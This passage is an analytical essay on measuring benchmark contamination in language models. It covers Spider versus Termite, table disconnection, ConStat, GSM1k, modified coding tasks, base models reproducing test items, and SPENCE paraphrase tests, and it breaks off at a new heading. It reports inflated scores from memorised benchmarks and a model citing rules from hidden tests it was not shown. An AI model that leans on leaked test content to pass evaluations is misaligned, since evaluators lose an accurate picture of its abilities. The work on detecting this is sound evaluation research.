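A model whose training data included the Stanford pages but not Spider could restore "grade", but it would tend to call the linking columns ID1 and ID2, which would count as wrong. The names that GPT-3.5 restored are therefore more informative than its score, but the study reports only the score. If the test hid one name in each table, two of the three hidden names belonged to linking columns, and the Stanford pages would not have supplied them. That points towards Spider as the source, although a model could also guess "friend_id" in a table called Friend whose other column is student_id.

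Another Spider database, world_1, has the same three tables (country, city and countrylanguage) as a sample database that MySQL's *Setting Up the world Database* offers for download. GPT-3.5 had very probably seen this schema many times outside Spider. Yet it averaged only 56% on the Text-to-SQL questions about world_1, below its Spider average, so familiarity with a database doesn't guarantee a high score. The study's list of DC-accuracy scores omits world_1, which would have been a useful comparison.

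The source of the memory matters for some uses of the Spider score but not others. It makes no difference to a company that wants to know how a model will do on its private database, because the company's schema is not in a public course or a public benchmark. But someone who accuses a developer of training on Spider needs evidence that the training data included Spider itself. The source also affects what else the model could remember. A copy of Spider contains the gold queries, while the MySQL download contains a database without Spider's questions. The Stanford pages include SQL answers to other questions about nearly the same tables.

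A builder could separate the two kinds of memory by hiding only names that are specific to Spider. Yu and colleagues corrected column names that made no sense, expanded abbreviations such as "stu_id", and created extra tables to link others. Where the original source survives, as it does for network_1, comparing it with Spider's version shows which names changed. A model that restores the changed names more often than people can guess them has probably seen Spider or a copy of it. A stricter test would give the model only the database's name and ask for the whole schema.

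### Removing the foreign keys and rows

Ranaldi and colleagues call their other test *adversarial table disconnection*. They deleted every foreign key declaration from the dumps, so that GPT-3.5 had to work out which columns to join. They also deleted all the sample rows, because matching values in two tables could reveal the link. All table and column names stayed the same.

Removed foreign keys are often easy to infer. In concert_singer, the stadium and concert tables both have a column called Stadium_ID, so removing the declaration makes little difference even to someone who has never seen the database. The names in network_1 are less helpful, because the model has to infer that friend_id refers to ID in the Highschooler table. Without the foreign keys, GPT-3.5 got one more medium question and one more hard question right on network_1, but two fewer extra-hard ones, so its total did not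 change.

Accuracy should fall on both datasets, but it should fall less on Spider if GPT-3.5 remembers Spider's schemas. The relevant figure is the *difference in differences*, which is the change on Spider minus the change on Termite. For easy questions:

```
extra loss on Termite = 0.97 - (-12.00) = 12.97 points
```

A positive number fits the memory explanation. Comparing changes in accuracy, rather than accuracy itself, removes any constant difference in difficulty between the datasets. The comparison still assumes that, without memory, the deletions would lower accuracy by the same number of points on both.

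| Hardness level | Change on Spider | Change on Termite | Extra loss on Termite | Standard error of Termite's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.97 | −12.00 | 12.97 | 5.3 |
| Medium | −4.50 | −3.36 | −1.14 | 5.3 |
| Hard | −0.12 | −5.66 | 5.54 | 9.6 |
| Extra-hard | −1.98 | −2.16 | 0.18 | 5.6 |

The standard errors come from the changes in the ten individual Termite databases. Those for the extra loss are somewhat larger because Spider's changes also vary between databases.

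The results match the prediction on easy and hard questions, go slightly against it on medium ones and show no effect on extra-hard ones. Only the easy result is clearly larger than its standard error. It is a little over two standard errors from zero, and one result of that size among four difficulty levels would not be very surprising by chance.

GPT-3.5 lost an average of 1.4 points across the levels on Spider and 5.8 on Termite. The extra loss on Termite is 4.4 points, with a standard error of at least 4.1. Much of the extra loss comes from one database, galleria, where average accuracy fell from 69% to 37.5%. Without galleria, the extra loss is 1.5 points.

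In their later Italian paper, Ranaldi and colleagues write that removing this information from Spider had "no significant impact on performance." That description of Spider is fair, but the average loss on Termite isn't statistically significant either.

The changes in hard scores come from only a few answers. Seven of the ten Termite databases had the same hard score before and after. GPT-3.5 lost two hard questions on galleria and two on coronavirus, while its hard score on recensioni rose from 0% to 50%. On Spider, one of the two medium questions about real_estate_properties accounts for 2.5 of the 4.5 points lost at the medium level.

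### How much models normally lose without foreign keys

GPT-3.5's small loss on Spider would be good evidence of memory if models normally needed foreign keys, but findings on whether they do are mixed. *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on Spider's validation split with four prompt styles without worked examples. Adding foreign keys raised its execution accuracy by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The effect on GPT-4 ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.6.

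Other systems depend on this information more. *SQLPrompt* (2023) reports that test suite accuracy fell from 63.2% to 57.3% when its prompt lacked primary keys (the columns that identify each row), foreign keys and database content. This is the closest parallel to table disconnection, which also removes both links and values. *A Survey on Employing Large Language Models for Text-to-SQL Tasks* (2024) lists several other systems whose accuracy dropped significantly without foreign keys. But in *Bridging the Gap* (2025), including the full set of foreign keys lowered accuracy by nearly 1%, possibly because the system already highlighted the relevant parts of the schema.

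A loss of 1.4 points on Spider is therefore unremarkable. It doesn't rule out memory, since the GPT-3.5 results with and without foreign keys also come from Spider, and memory could have reduced those losses too. A tester would need many unseen databases to measure how much the deletions lower the score of a model that hasn't memorised the data. Termite has only ten, and the average loss of 5.8 points on them is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about 15 points.

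### The fall on easy questions

The largest effect was on easy queries, which Ranaldi and colleagues describe as using only one table, so a model doesn't need foreign keys to write them. If GPT-3.5 struggled on Termite because it couldn't find the joins, the loss should have been largest on the harder questions. For the three levels above easy, the average loss was 3.7 points on Termite and 2.2 on Spider, a difference of only 1.5 points.

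The missing rows are a more plausible cause, because rows show how a column stores its values. A question about female players, for example, might require the value "F", "femmina" or "donna". Rows also help to explain a column with an unclear name, and GPT-3.5 may have relied on this more in Italian.

However, Spider's rows were removed too, and its score on easy questions did not fall. Spider's values may be easier to guess, or GPT-3.5 may have memorised them verbatim. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

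Chance could also explain much of the fall. Termite has about 50 easy questions, and the 12-point loss is a net loss of six correct answers, two each on galleria and centri and one each on coronavirus and bowling. The Italian paper, which appears to use the same run of GPT-3.5 on the original dumps, reports a temperature of 1. At that setting the model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a different query the next time.

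A net loss of six is more surprising if fewer answers changed. If only six changed and all got worse, the probability of a split that uneven in either direction by chance is about 3%. If nine got worse and three got better, it is about 15%. The study reports only percentages for each database, so both are possible. These calculations treat the answers as independent, although answers about the same database share a summary.

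### A cleaner version of the test

Table disconnection deletes both the links between tables and the rows, and a cleaner version would vary the two separately. Ordinary rows can reveal the links through their ID values, so a builder can keep the rows but leave those values out. For concert_singer, the dump would still show that a singer's country is "France", but not which stadium hosted which concert.

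| | Foreign keys kept | Foreign keys deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Rows without ID values** | Baseline | Tests memory of the links |
| **No rows** | Tests memory of the values | Table disconnection |

If the tester also removes the ID values from the baseline, the two prompts in the top row differ only in their foreign keys. The two in the left-hand column differ only in the remaining values. The tester should send each of the four prompts to the model several times, with a new summary each time, to measure how much the scores vary when the dump stays the same.

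The tester should also separate questions whose gold query joins tables from those that use a single table, because the hardness levels mix the two. The single-table questions serve as a control when the tester removes the foreign keys. If GPT-3.5 has memorised Spider's foreign keys, removing the keys from both datasets should lower its accuracy on join questions more in Termite than in Spider, while its accuracy on single-table questions should stay about the same in both.

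The test is most informative for links that are hard to guess from the column names, such as friend_id and ID in network_1. A builder should ask people who have never seen the schemas to guess the links from the names alone, then compare Spider and Termite on links of about equal difficulty. Otherwise, a dataset with clearer names would lose less accuracy and appear to be the one the model had memorised.

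## Comparing many models to separate difficulty from memorisation

GPT-3.5 averaged 11.4 points lower on Termite than on Spider, but this might be because Termite is harder, not because GPT-3.5 had memorised Spider. Testing other models on both datasets can help separate these explanations, because a harder dataset lowers every model's score, while memorisation raises only the Spider scores of the models that memorised Spider.

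In this invented example, four models take both tests:

| Model | Termite | Spider | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 47% | 12 points |
| B | 50% | 61% | 11 points |
| C | 65% | 74% | 9 points |
| D | 50% | 78% | 28 points |

Termite seems to be about 11 points harder than Spider for models A, B and C. Model D does as well as B on Termite, so we would expect it to get about 61% on Spider. It gets 78%, and the extra 17 points are a better estimate of its memorisation than the full 28-point gap between its two scores.

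### How ConStat estimates the excess

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. It defines a model as contaminated if, relative to other models, the model does significantly better on the original benchmark than on a similar new one. By this definition, a model that trained on Spider but gained nothing from it is not contaminated, while one that its developer picked from hundreds of candidates for its high Spider score could be, even without having trained on any Spider questions.

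The test has five steps:

1. Choose a varied set of reference models (the study used 20) and add an imaginary model that guesses at random. Score them all on both datasets.
2. Sort the scores on each dataset separately and pair them by rank. The fifth-best score on the new dataset goes with the fifth-best on the original, even if the two come from different models. This makes the result less sensitive to noise in individual scores.
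3. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs. It shows the score to expect on the original benchmark for any score on the new dataset.
4. Find the suspect model's expected score on this curve and subtract it from the model's real score.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled models and questions to see how much the answer varies.

In symbols, *S*(M) is model M's score on a dataset and *F*(x) is the share of reference models that score x or lower on it:

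```
H(x)   = F_original^(-1)( F_new(x) )
excess = S_original(M) - H( S_new(M) )
```

*H* first converts a score on the new dataset into a rank among the reference models, then converts that rank into a score on the original benchmark. With only 20 models, *H* would be a staircase, so the method replaces it with the smooth curve that minimises

```
sum of squared distances from the pairs  +  λ × ∫ H''(x)^2 dx
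```

The second term penalises bends. A larger λ gives a straighter curve, and the method chooses λ by checking how well the curve predicts pairs left out of the fit.

In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustrative example, a model scores 60% on the new dataset. From that score, the curve predicts 37% on the original benchmark, but the model gets 72%, an excess of 35 points. The difference between the model's two scores is only 12 points, which understates the inflation because the original benchmark is much harder than the new dataset.

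The resampling in the last step produces a lower bound and a p-value. If the estimates average 8 points and 95% of them are below 12, the lower bound is 2 × 8 − 12 = 4 points.

Dekoninck and colleagues also simulated what happens without the correction. They gave an uncontaminated model two benchmarks of 1,000 questions, an original on which it should score about 69% and a harder new one on which it should score about 46%. Comparing the two scores directly falsely flagged the model as contaminated far too often, but ConStat did not. Ranaldi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's scores on Spider and Termite directly, so their result has this weakness unless the two datasets are equally hard.

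### A test on deliberately contaminated models

Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether ConStat detects real contamination by deliberately contaminating models. They trained 70 copies of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, on questions from four popular benchmarks, varying the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and other settings. They discarded nine copies whose training had ended badly. Of the 61 that remained, 46 had trained on the original questions and 15 on reworded versions.

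Each model trained on half of a benchmark, so the difference between its scores on the two halves shows how much memorisation raised its score. The table shows results for three of the Llama models, all trained on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The last two columns compare GSM8K with reworded copies of its problems and with new problems.

| Training | GSM8K score | True gain | Estimate from reworded problems | Estimate from new problems |
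|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 92.1% | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Original problems, one pass | 25.2% | 7.9 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Reworded problems | 64.6% | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |

With new questions, ConStat flagged 60 of the 61 models (98.4%). With reworded questions, it flagged 41 of the 46 that had trained on the original wording (89.1%). The best rival methods flagged 70.5% and 84.8% respectively, even though the researchers had tuned them with uncontaminated questions that a real investigator wouldn't have.

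Comparing scores on the new questions failed to detect memorisation in only one model. Memorisation had raised that model's score by about six points, but ConStat estimated a gain of two. A six-point gain would matter on Spider, and Termite could miss it because it has only a fifth as many questions as the new datasets in this test.

The estimates also tend to be slightly high. On GSM8K, the estimate exceeded the true gain for 17 of the 18 contaminated models, by about four points on average. This may be because training on half of the benchmark also raised scores on the other half, which would make the "true" gain too small. All 61 models had trained on test material, so detection rates for new questions do not measure false alarms. Evidence on false alarms comes mainly from the simulations.

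### Three kinds of contamination

Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of contamination by how far the inflated performance carries over:

| Kind | The new dataset contains | The model's advantage disappears when |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The original questions, reworded | The wording changes |
| Sample-specific | New questions of the same kind | The questions are new |
| Benchmark-specific | Another benchmark for the same task | The style or format of the test changes |

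They consider syntax-specific contamination the worst kind, because the model has learned little beyond the exact text. But a test with reworded questions misses models that have learned the questions more flexibly. The Llama model trained on reworded problems gained 50 points, and the comparison with reworded problems did not detect the contamination.

Termite is closest to the second kind of dataset, so an excess on Spider would indicate sample-specific contamination. Pattern-level memorisation would mostly go undetected, as it does in the plain accuracy gap. A comparison with a Text-to-SQL benchmark of the third kind, such as BIRD, would show it more clearly.

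If Termite's questions are in Italian, it also resembles the third kind, where the results are hard to interpret. For example, Phi-2 had an excess of 39 points on GSM8K when Dekoninck and colleagues compared that benchmark with MathQA, another arithmetic benchmark. Models could write out their working on GSM8K but had to choose an option immediately on MathQA. Phi-2's training had emphasised step-by-step reasoning, so it probably did much worse without the working. Similarly, a model that is unusually weak in Italian could show an excess on Spider.

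### GSM1k, a hand-written counterpart to GSM8K

The best-known matched dataset for a language benchmark is GSM1k, which Scale AI commissioned as a counterpart to GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for 63 models on both. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are dated, but the study shows how useful it is to compare many models.

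Annotators saw three GSM8K problems that take a given number of steps to solve and wrote a new problem with the same number of steps, without using a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The team then cut the set to 1,205 so its answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because large numbers are harder for models.

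GSM1k's difficulty checks were stronger than Termite's in one respect, since people had to work out answers instead of choosing from three options. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes and 4.1 GSM8K problems, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, annotators picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

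Zhang and colleagues also tested models too old to have seen GSM8K. This is a good idea in principle, but GPT-2 got only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k right, and scores this low can't show which dataset is harder.

Yi 6B Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, and Zhang and colleagues saw a weaker version of this pattern in Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Across all 63 models, the median gap was 1.7 points. The drop was statistically significant at the 5% level for 17 models, compared with the one or two expected by chance alone.

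Dekoninck and colleagues object that slight differences between GSM8K and GSM1k might explain part of these drops. Difficulty can't explain all of them, because a harder test should lower the scores of similarly able models by similar amounts. Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B scored almost the same on GSM8K, at 56.6% and 55.2%, but on GSM1k Phi-2 fell to 50.4% while Llama 2 70B fell only to 54.4%.

The scores also allow a rough version of ConStat by hand. Six of the models scored between 74.6% and 75.5% on GSM1k:

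| Model | GSM1k | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| Mistral Medium | 75.5% | 79.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini (4k) | 74.8% | 78.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini (128k) | 74.6% | 75.7% |

The other five models average 77.2% on GSM8K, so Math-Shepherd's excess is about five points, smaller than its accuracy gap of seven. Four of those five are Phi or Mistral models, which may have memorised some of GSM8K themselves, in which case five points would underestimate the excess.

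GPT-3.5, which lost 11 points between Spider and Termite, lost only one here. It may still have memorised Spider, since a model can have been trained on one benchmark and not another, but this result rules out a general tendency to do worse on new data.

#### How far the estimates agree

The choice of new questions can change the result considerably. Mistral 7B scored 39% on GSM8K in both studies. It scored 2.7 points lower on GSM1k, a gap that is not statistically significant. ConStat estimated an excess of 8.3 points using about 1,000 problems written by GPT-4 Turbo. The margins of error overlap, so some of the difference may be due to chance. But synthetic problems can also differ from human ones in ways that suit some models better than others. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that they are probably easier for the model that wrote them, a problem Termite avoids by using hand-written questions.

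The gap between the two datasets can also depend on the prompt. DeepSeekMath 7B scored three points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the study's standard prompt, but six points lower with another prompt. Changing the prompt also raised its GSM8K score from 19% to 76%, probably because the standard prompt led it to write answers in a format that the automatic scoring rejected. A comparison of many models has to confirm that each one answers in the required format, or the curve will include failures unrelated to arithmetic or SQL.

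#### Whether the drops come from recall

If memorisation causes the accuracy drops, models with larger drops should also assign higher probability to the GSM8K test problems. Zhang and colleagues measured this probability, adjusted for length, and found a rank correlation of 0.36 with the accuracy drop (p = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but the paper's other statistics fit a correlation of 0.36 better. This correlation is modest, and several models don't follow the pattern.

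Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops in score, although it did not assign the test problems an especially high likelihood. Its developers had trained it using a second model that graded solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though they assigned the problems a high likelihood and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

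Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that Zhang and colleagues considered free of overfitting. It seems unlikely that Mistral excluded the test only from its largest model's training data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this difficulty whether or not it has seen the old ones. A strong enough model could therefore have memorised all of Spider and still show no accuracy gap.

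### Modified coding tasks in late 2026

The same question applies to coding benchmarks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) called that widely used benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended another. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark from the company Datacurve, tests AI agents on adding features to software (*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*).

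In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. One change, for example, is to require lowercase filenames. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, reran the comparison on 89 tasks with two recent Chinese models:

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
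|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Drops of this size are probably not due to chance, since the standard error of each is about seven points or less. Qin and colleagues take them as a sign that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks. But they tested only two models and had no way to correct for difficulty. The two models fell by nearly the same amount, which we would expect either if the modified tasks were harder for all models or if both models had learned the original tasks equally well.

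A small change could easily make these tasks harder, because an agent has to pass every test to get credit. *SWE-Residual* (2026), which restarts agents from code that earlier runs left unfinished, collected 165 such attempts at DeepSWE tasks. More than half of them failed only one to three tests, so one extra requirement could turn many passes into failures even if no model had memorised the original tasks.

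Memory can also hurt performance on a modified task. An agent that remembers the original might follow the old filename rule and fail a task it could otherwise have solved. The drop then combines the help that memory gave on the original, the harm it did on the modified version and any extra difficulty. Termite is simpler in this respect, because nothing in its pharmacy or bowling databases contradicts what a model remembers about Spider.

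These two scores show that success on the original tasks does not fully carry over to close variants, which is useful to know when choosing a coding agent, whatever the cause. Attributing the drop to memorisation would require testing both versions on models of similar ability that can't have learned the original tasks.

Qin and colleagues have more specific evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. An automatic judge found that the model, while solving tasks, mentioned rules that appear in the hidden tests but not in the instructions on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the exact range of notes that the hidden test allows for each of the four voices. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so this could have been a good guess, but guessing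 doesn't easily explain why the newer model mentioned hidden rules so much more often.

### Test questions inside base models

The strongest evidence from the same study comes from *base models*, which continue whatever text they receive and have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Qin and colleagues gave four of them some solved examples and a test question, let them keep writing after they had answered, and checked the continuation for other questions from the same test set. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer, apart from differences in spacing and capital letters.

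| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Hy3 Preview | MiMo V2.5 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |

Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". This is much more direct evidence of memorisation than an accuracy gap, because no difference in difficulty could make a model write out questions it had never seen. However, the method can overstate memorisation when items are predictable. All four models "leaked" about 13% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in near-identical pairs, so a model that has just read one can produce the other. A score of zero doesn't rule out memorisation either, since a model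 may have memorised a question without writing it out.

Leakage and inflated scores are still different things. To show how much a score could depend on leaked questions, Qin and colleagues recalculated it with all of them marked wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. The recalculated score probably understates what ERNIE can do, because it gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved without memory. The published figures also make it possible to work out ERNIE's accuracy on the leaked questions and on the rest:

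| Benchmark | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 87% |
| GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% |

On the two easier benchmarks, ERNIE did almost as well on questions it had not reproduced. On GPQA-Main, the difference was 26 points, and it scored 50% on the remaining questions, about what the other three models scored on the whole benchmark. Memory therefore seems to have helped most on problems the model could not already solve. The comparison is imperfect because ERNIE may also have seen some of the remaining questions, and the ones it reproduced could be easier.

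Spider was not among the 20 benchmarks in the study, but the same method would suit it. A tester could give a base model several of Spider's validation questions with their gold queries and see whether the model continues with the next ones in the file.

### What it would take to run ConStat on Termite

The computing would be easy. Twenty reference models and GPT-3.5 would each answer 1,237 questions, or about 26,000 queries, and software would score nearly all the answers automatically. Every model would need the same database dumps and instructions. Running open-weight models on the researchers' own computers would avoid sending Termite to more companies.

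The reference models should include some that score higher than GPT-3.5 on Termite and some that score lower, so that the curve is reliable around GPT-3.5's score of 50%. Of the models that Nissim and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 70B would be useful because it scored 46%, while Minerva would add little because it scored only 4%. ConStat's hypothetical random guesser would also add little, because random SQL scores about zero on both datasets.

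Termite's small size is a bigger problem. It has 202 questions from ten databases, while ConStat's simulations used 1,000 questions per benchmark. The resampling step should also draw whole databases instead of single questions, because questions about the same database are not independent.

Reference models could reduce the effect of an unusually difficult database. If recensioni is hard for every model, it lowers all the Termite scores, and the curve corrects for it. But this works only to the extent that the same databases are hard for different models. There was no sign that the same Termite databases were hard for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, so the correction might remove little of the noise, and a larger dataset would still be necessary. Creating GSM1k cost about $180,000, or $150 for each problem in the final set. At that rate, the 960 questions for 48 twin databases would cost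 about $144,000, not including the cost of designing the databases.

The curve also corrects only for difficulties that affect models of similar ability equally. Italian questions would lower most models' scores, and the curve would account for the typical drop. But a model trained on unusually little Italian would drop further, and the extra drop would look like memorisation of Spider. Translating Termite into English would remove this problem.

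#### If every reference model has seen Spider

Spider has been public since 2018, so most models trained on web text since then may have seen at least part of it. Suppose that Spider and Termite are equally hard but that every reference model gains ten points on Spider from memory. The curve will then predict 60% on Spider for a model that gets 50% on Termite. ConStat would give these results for three models:

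| Model's true gain from memory | Termite | Spider | Estimated excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | −10 points |
| 10 points | 50% | 60% | 0 points |
| 25 points | 50% | 75% | 15 points |

The model in the middle row appears uncontaminated even though it has memorised as much of Spider as the other models. The reference scores would be the same if no reference model had memorised anything and Termite were ten points harder. Adding more models of the same sort cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

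Dekoninck and colleagues accept that their method measures contamination only relative to the reference models. They point out that contaminated reference models make a false accusation less likely, and that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. Both points are fair, but a relative score can't show how much Spider overstates models' performance on a private database. They also test each reference model against the others and can remove any that stand out, as they did with Mistral 7B. This check finds a model that has memorised more than the others, but it can't detect memorisation common to all of them.

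Settling the matter would require at least one capable model that has definitely not seen Spider. Its accuracy gap would directly measure the difference in difficulty, though chance and the model's own strengths and weaknesses would also affect the result. GPT-2 is old enough not to have seen Spider but is far too weak. A model such as OLMo is a better candidate because its developers publish its training data, which researchers could search for Spider's schemas and gold queries. If they found any, they could train a new model on the same data with Spider removed. They would have to search for reworded versions as well as copies, because the Llama model trained only on reworded GSM8K problems still gained 50 points.

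## Rewording the original questions instead of replacing them

Most of the work in building a matched dataset is writing new databases and gold queries. An easier test keeps the original databases and queries and rewords only the questions. In concert_singer, "Show the stadium names without any concert" could become "Which stadiums have never hosted a concert?" A model that recalls the gold query from the original wording should do worse on the new one.

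Both wordings need the same SQL on the same database, so their structure matches exactly, and an unusually difficult schema affects both scores. The new wording can still be harder to understand, though, and the schema is as familiar as before:

| What a model might remember from Spider | Helps on reworded questions | Helps on a matched dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The gold query for a particular question | Less | No |
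| The names of the columns in stadium | Yes | No |
| The country column contains "France" | Yes | No |
| Spider's usual ways of phrasing a question | Less | Yes, if it copies Spider's style |
| Query templates, such as exclusion with `NOT IN` | Yes | Yes |

Rewording the questions therefore misses a model's memorisation of the schema, which a matched dataset can detect. But it can reveal that the model depends on the style of Spider's questions, a form of pattern-level memorisation that a matched dataset misses.

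### Earlier altered versions of Spider

Researchers first reworded Spider to find out how well models understood the questions. *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Spider-Syn, which replaces words that refer to tables, columns or values with synonyms and leaves the SQL unchanged. A question about "dog pets" became one about "puppy pets", although the database still stores "dog". RAT-SQL, a leading system at the time, built on the language model BERT, matched the gold query on 69.7% of the original validation questions and 48.2% of the altered ones.

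RAT-SQL had trained on Spider's training questions but not on the validation questions, and BERT had learned from Wikipedia and books. A model can therefore lose 21 points from rewording without having memorised the test. RAT-SQL had probably learned from the training questions to look for column names in the question, since Spider's questions often contain them.

Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020) created Spider-Realistic in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*. They took 508 of Spider's more complex validation questions and deleted or reworded the column names, except those of the columns to return. For example, they changed pets that "have a greater weight than 10" to pets that "are over 10 lbs". RAT-SQL's execution accuracy was 72.3% on the whole validation split and 62.1% on these questions, but part of the difference arises because the selected questions were already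 harder.

*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the effects of 17 kinds of alteration: three to the database, nine to the question, and five to the gold query along with the matching words in the question. The loss depends heavily on which words change. PICARD, the most robust system tested, fell from 72.5% to 53.0% when synonyms replaced the values in a question. It fell only from 79.6% to 78.3% in a control group where the sentences changed but the words that point to columns, values and SQL operations did not.

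The five alterations to the gold query can also test verbatim memorisation more directly. If a question about the three youngest winners becomes one about the eight youngest, a model that reproduces the old gold query will get it wrong. PICARD lost an average of 2.3 points on these five sets.

### How SPENCE measures sensitivity to wording

*SPENCE*, which a team at Oracle presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests for contamination in five steps:

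1. GPT-5 receives a database schema and a gold query and writes ten questions that the query answers. The published prompt does not include the original question.
2. Software ranks the ten paraphrases by how much their grammatical structure differs from the original's. Rank 1 is the closest and rank 10 the most distant.
3. A language model converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The team discards paraphrases whose numbers are too far from the original's, using a cut-off chosen by hand.
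4. The tested model answers the originals and the paraphrases. At each rank, the team compares accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on the originals of the same questions, because the filter removes different questions at different ranks.
5. A rank correlation, Kendall's tau, shows how consistently accuracy falls as the paraphrases become more distant.

The ranking uses *tree edit distance*. A parser turns each question into a tree in which every word hangs from the word it depends on. Here are the trees for "How many singers do we have?" and "How many singers are recorded in the database?", without the question marks:

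```
have                    recorded
├── singers             ├── singers
│   └── many            │   └── many
│       └── How         │       └── How
├── do                  ├── are
└── we                  └── in
                            └── database
                                └── the
```

The distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one tree into the other. Here it is five, with three replacements ("have" becomes "recorded", "do" becomes "are" and "we" becomes "in") and two insertions ("database" and "the"). The branch for "How many singers" stays the same.

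For Kendall's tau, one takes every pair of ranks and checks which has the higher accuracy relative to the originals:

```
tau = (pairs where accuracy rises with rank - pairs where it falls)
      / number of pairs
```

Ten ranks make 45 pairs. If accuracy falls in 43 of them and rises in two, tau is (2 − 43) / 45 = −0.91. Tau measures how consistently accuracy falls, not by how much, so a loss of a tenth of a point at every step would give −1.

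### Results on four benchmarks

The team tested six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. Besides Spider and BIRD, they used SParC and CoSQL, whose questions form conversations. GPT-5 reworded only the last question of each conversation.

| Benchmark | Released | Mean tau, all ranks | Mean tau, ranks 3 to 10 | Change in accuracy |
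|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 | −0.88 | Falls from rank 1 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 | −0.63 | Falls from rank 4 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 | −0.64 | Falls from about rank 6 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 | −0.37 | Stays close to zero |

On Spider, every model lost more than 10 to 15 points at ranks 8 to 10. On BIRD, the 95% interval for tau included zero for five of the six models. These intervals come from resampling the ten ranks, so they do not account for chance variation between questions and databases.

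The team interprets the weakening from Spider to BIRD as a sign that models have seen more of the older benchmarks. In the abstract in the *SPENCE* conference record, they make the stronger claim that BIRD "appears largely uncontaminated".

### Length, word overlap, schema links and the paraphraser

The team checked several other explanations for the falls in accuracy, including whether distant paraphrases were longer or shared fewer words with the originals. The distributions of length were similar at ranks 1, 5 and 10. To measure overlap, the team divided the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two. The two questions about singers share three of 11 words, so their overlap is 0.27. GPT-4o mini's accuracy still fell with rank among paraphrases with an overlap below 0.2 and among those between 0.2 and 0.4.

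Paraphrases might also lose the words that connect a question to the schema, as in Spider-Syn. The team read a number of failures and found no broken links, which is plausible because GPT-5 was given the schema. But the paraphrases in the printed Spider example lose a different kind of clue. The original question is "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?", and the gold query begins `SELECT DISTINCT Country`. Three paraphrases replace "distinct" with "unique" or "different", and the model left out `DISTINCT` for each of them. The original question contains the SQL keyword itself, so losing it could cause the mistake even in a model that had never seen Spider.

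Finally, the team had Llama 4 Maverick write the Spider paraphrases instead of GPT-5. Accuracy fell with rank again, and the team describes the slopes as comparable. At rank 10, however, the three tested models lost 6.2 to 8.0 points, versus more than 10 with GPT-5's paraphrases. A good part of the loss therefore depends on which model writes the paraphrases.

### Whether the falls come from memory

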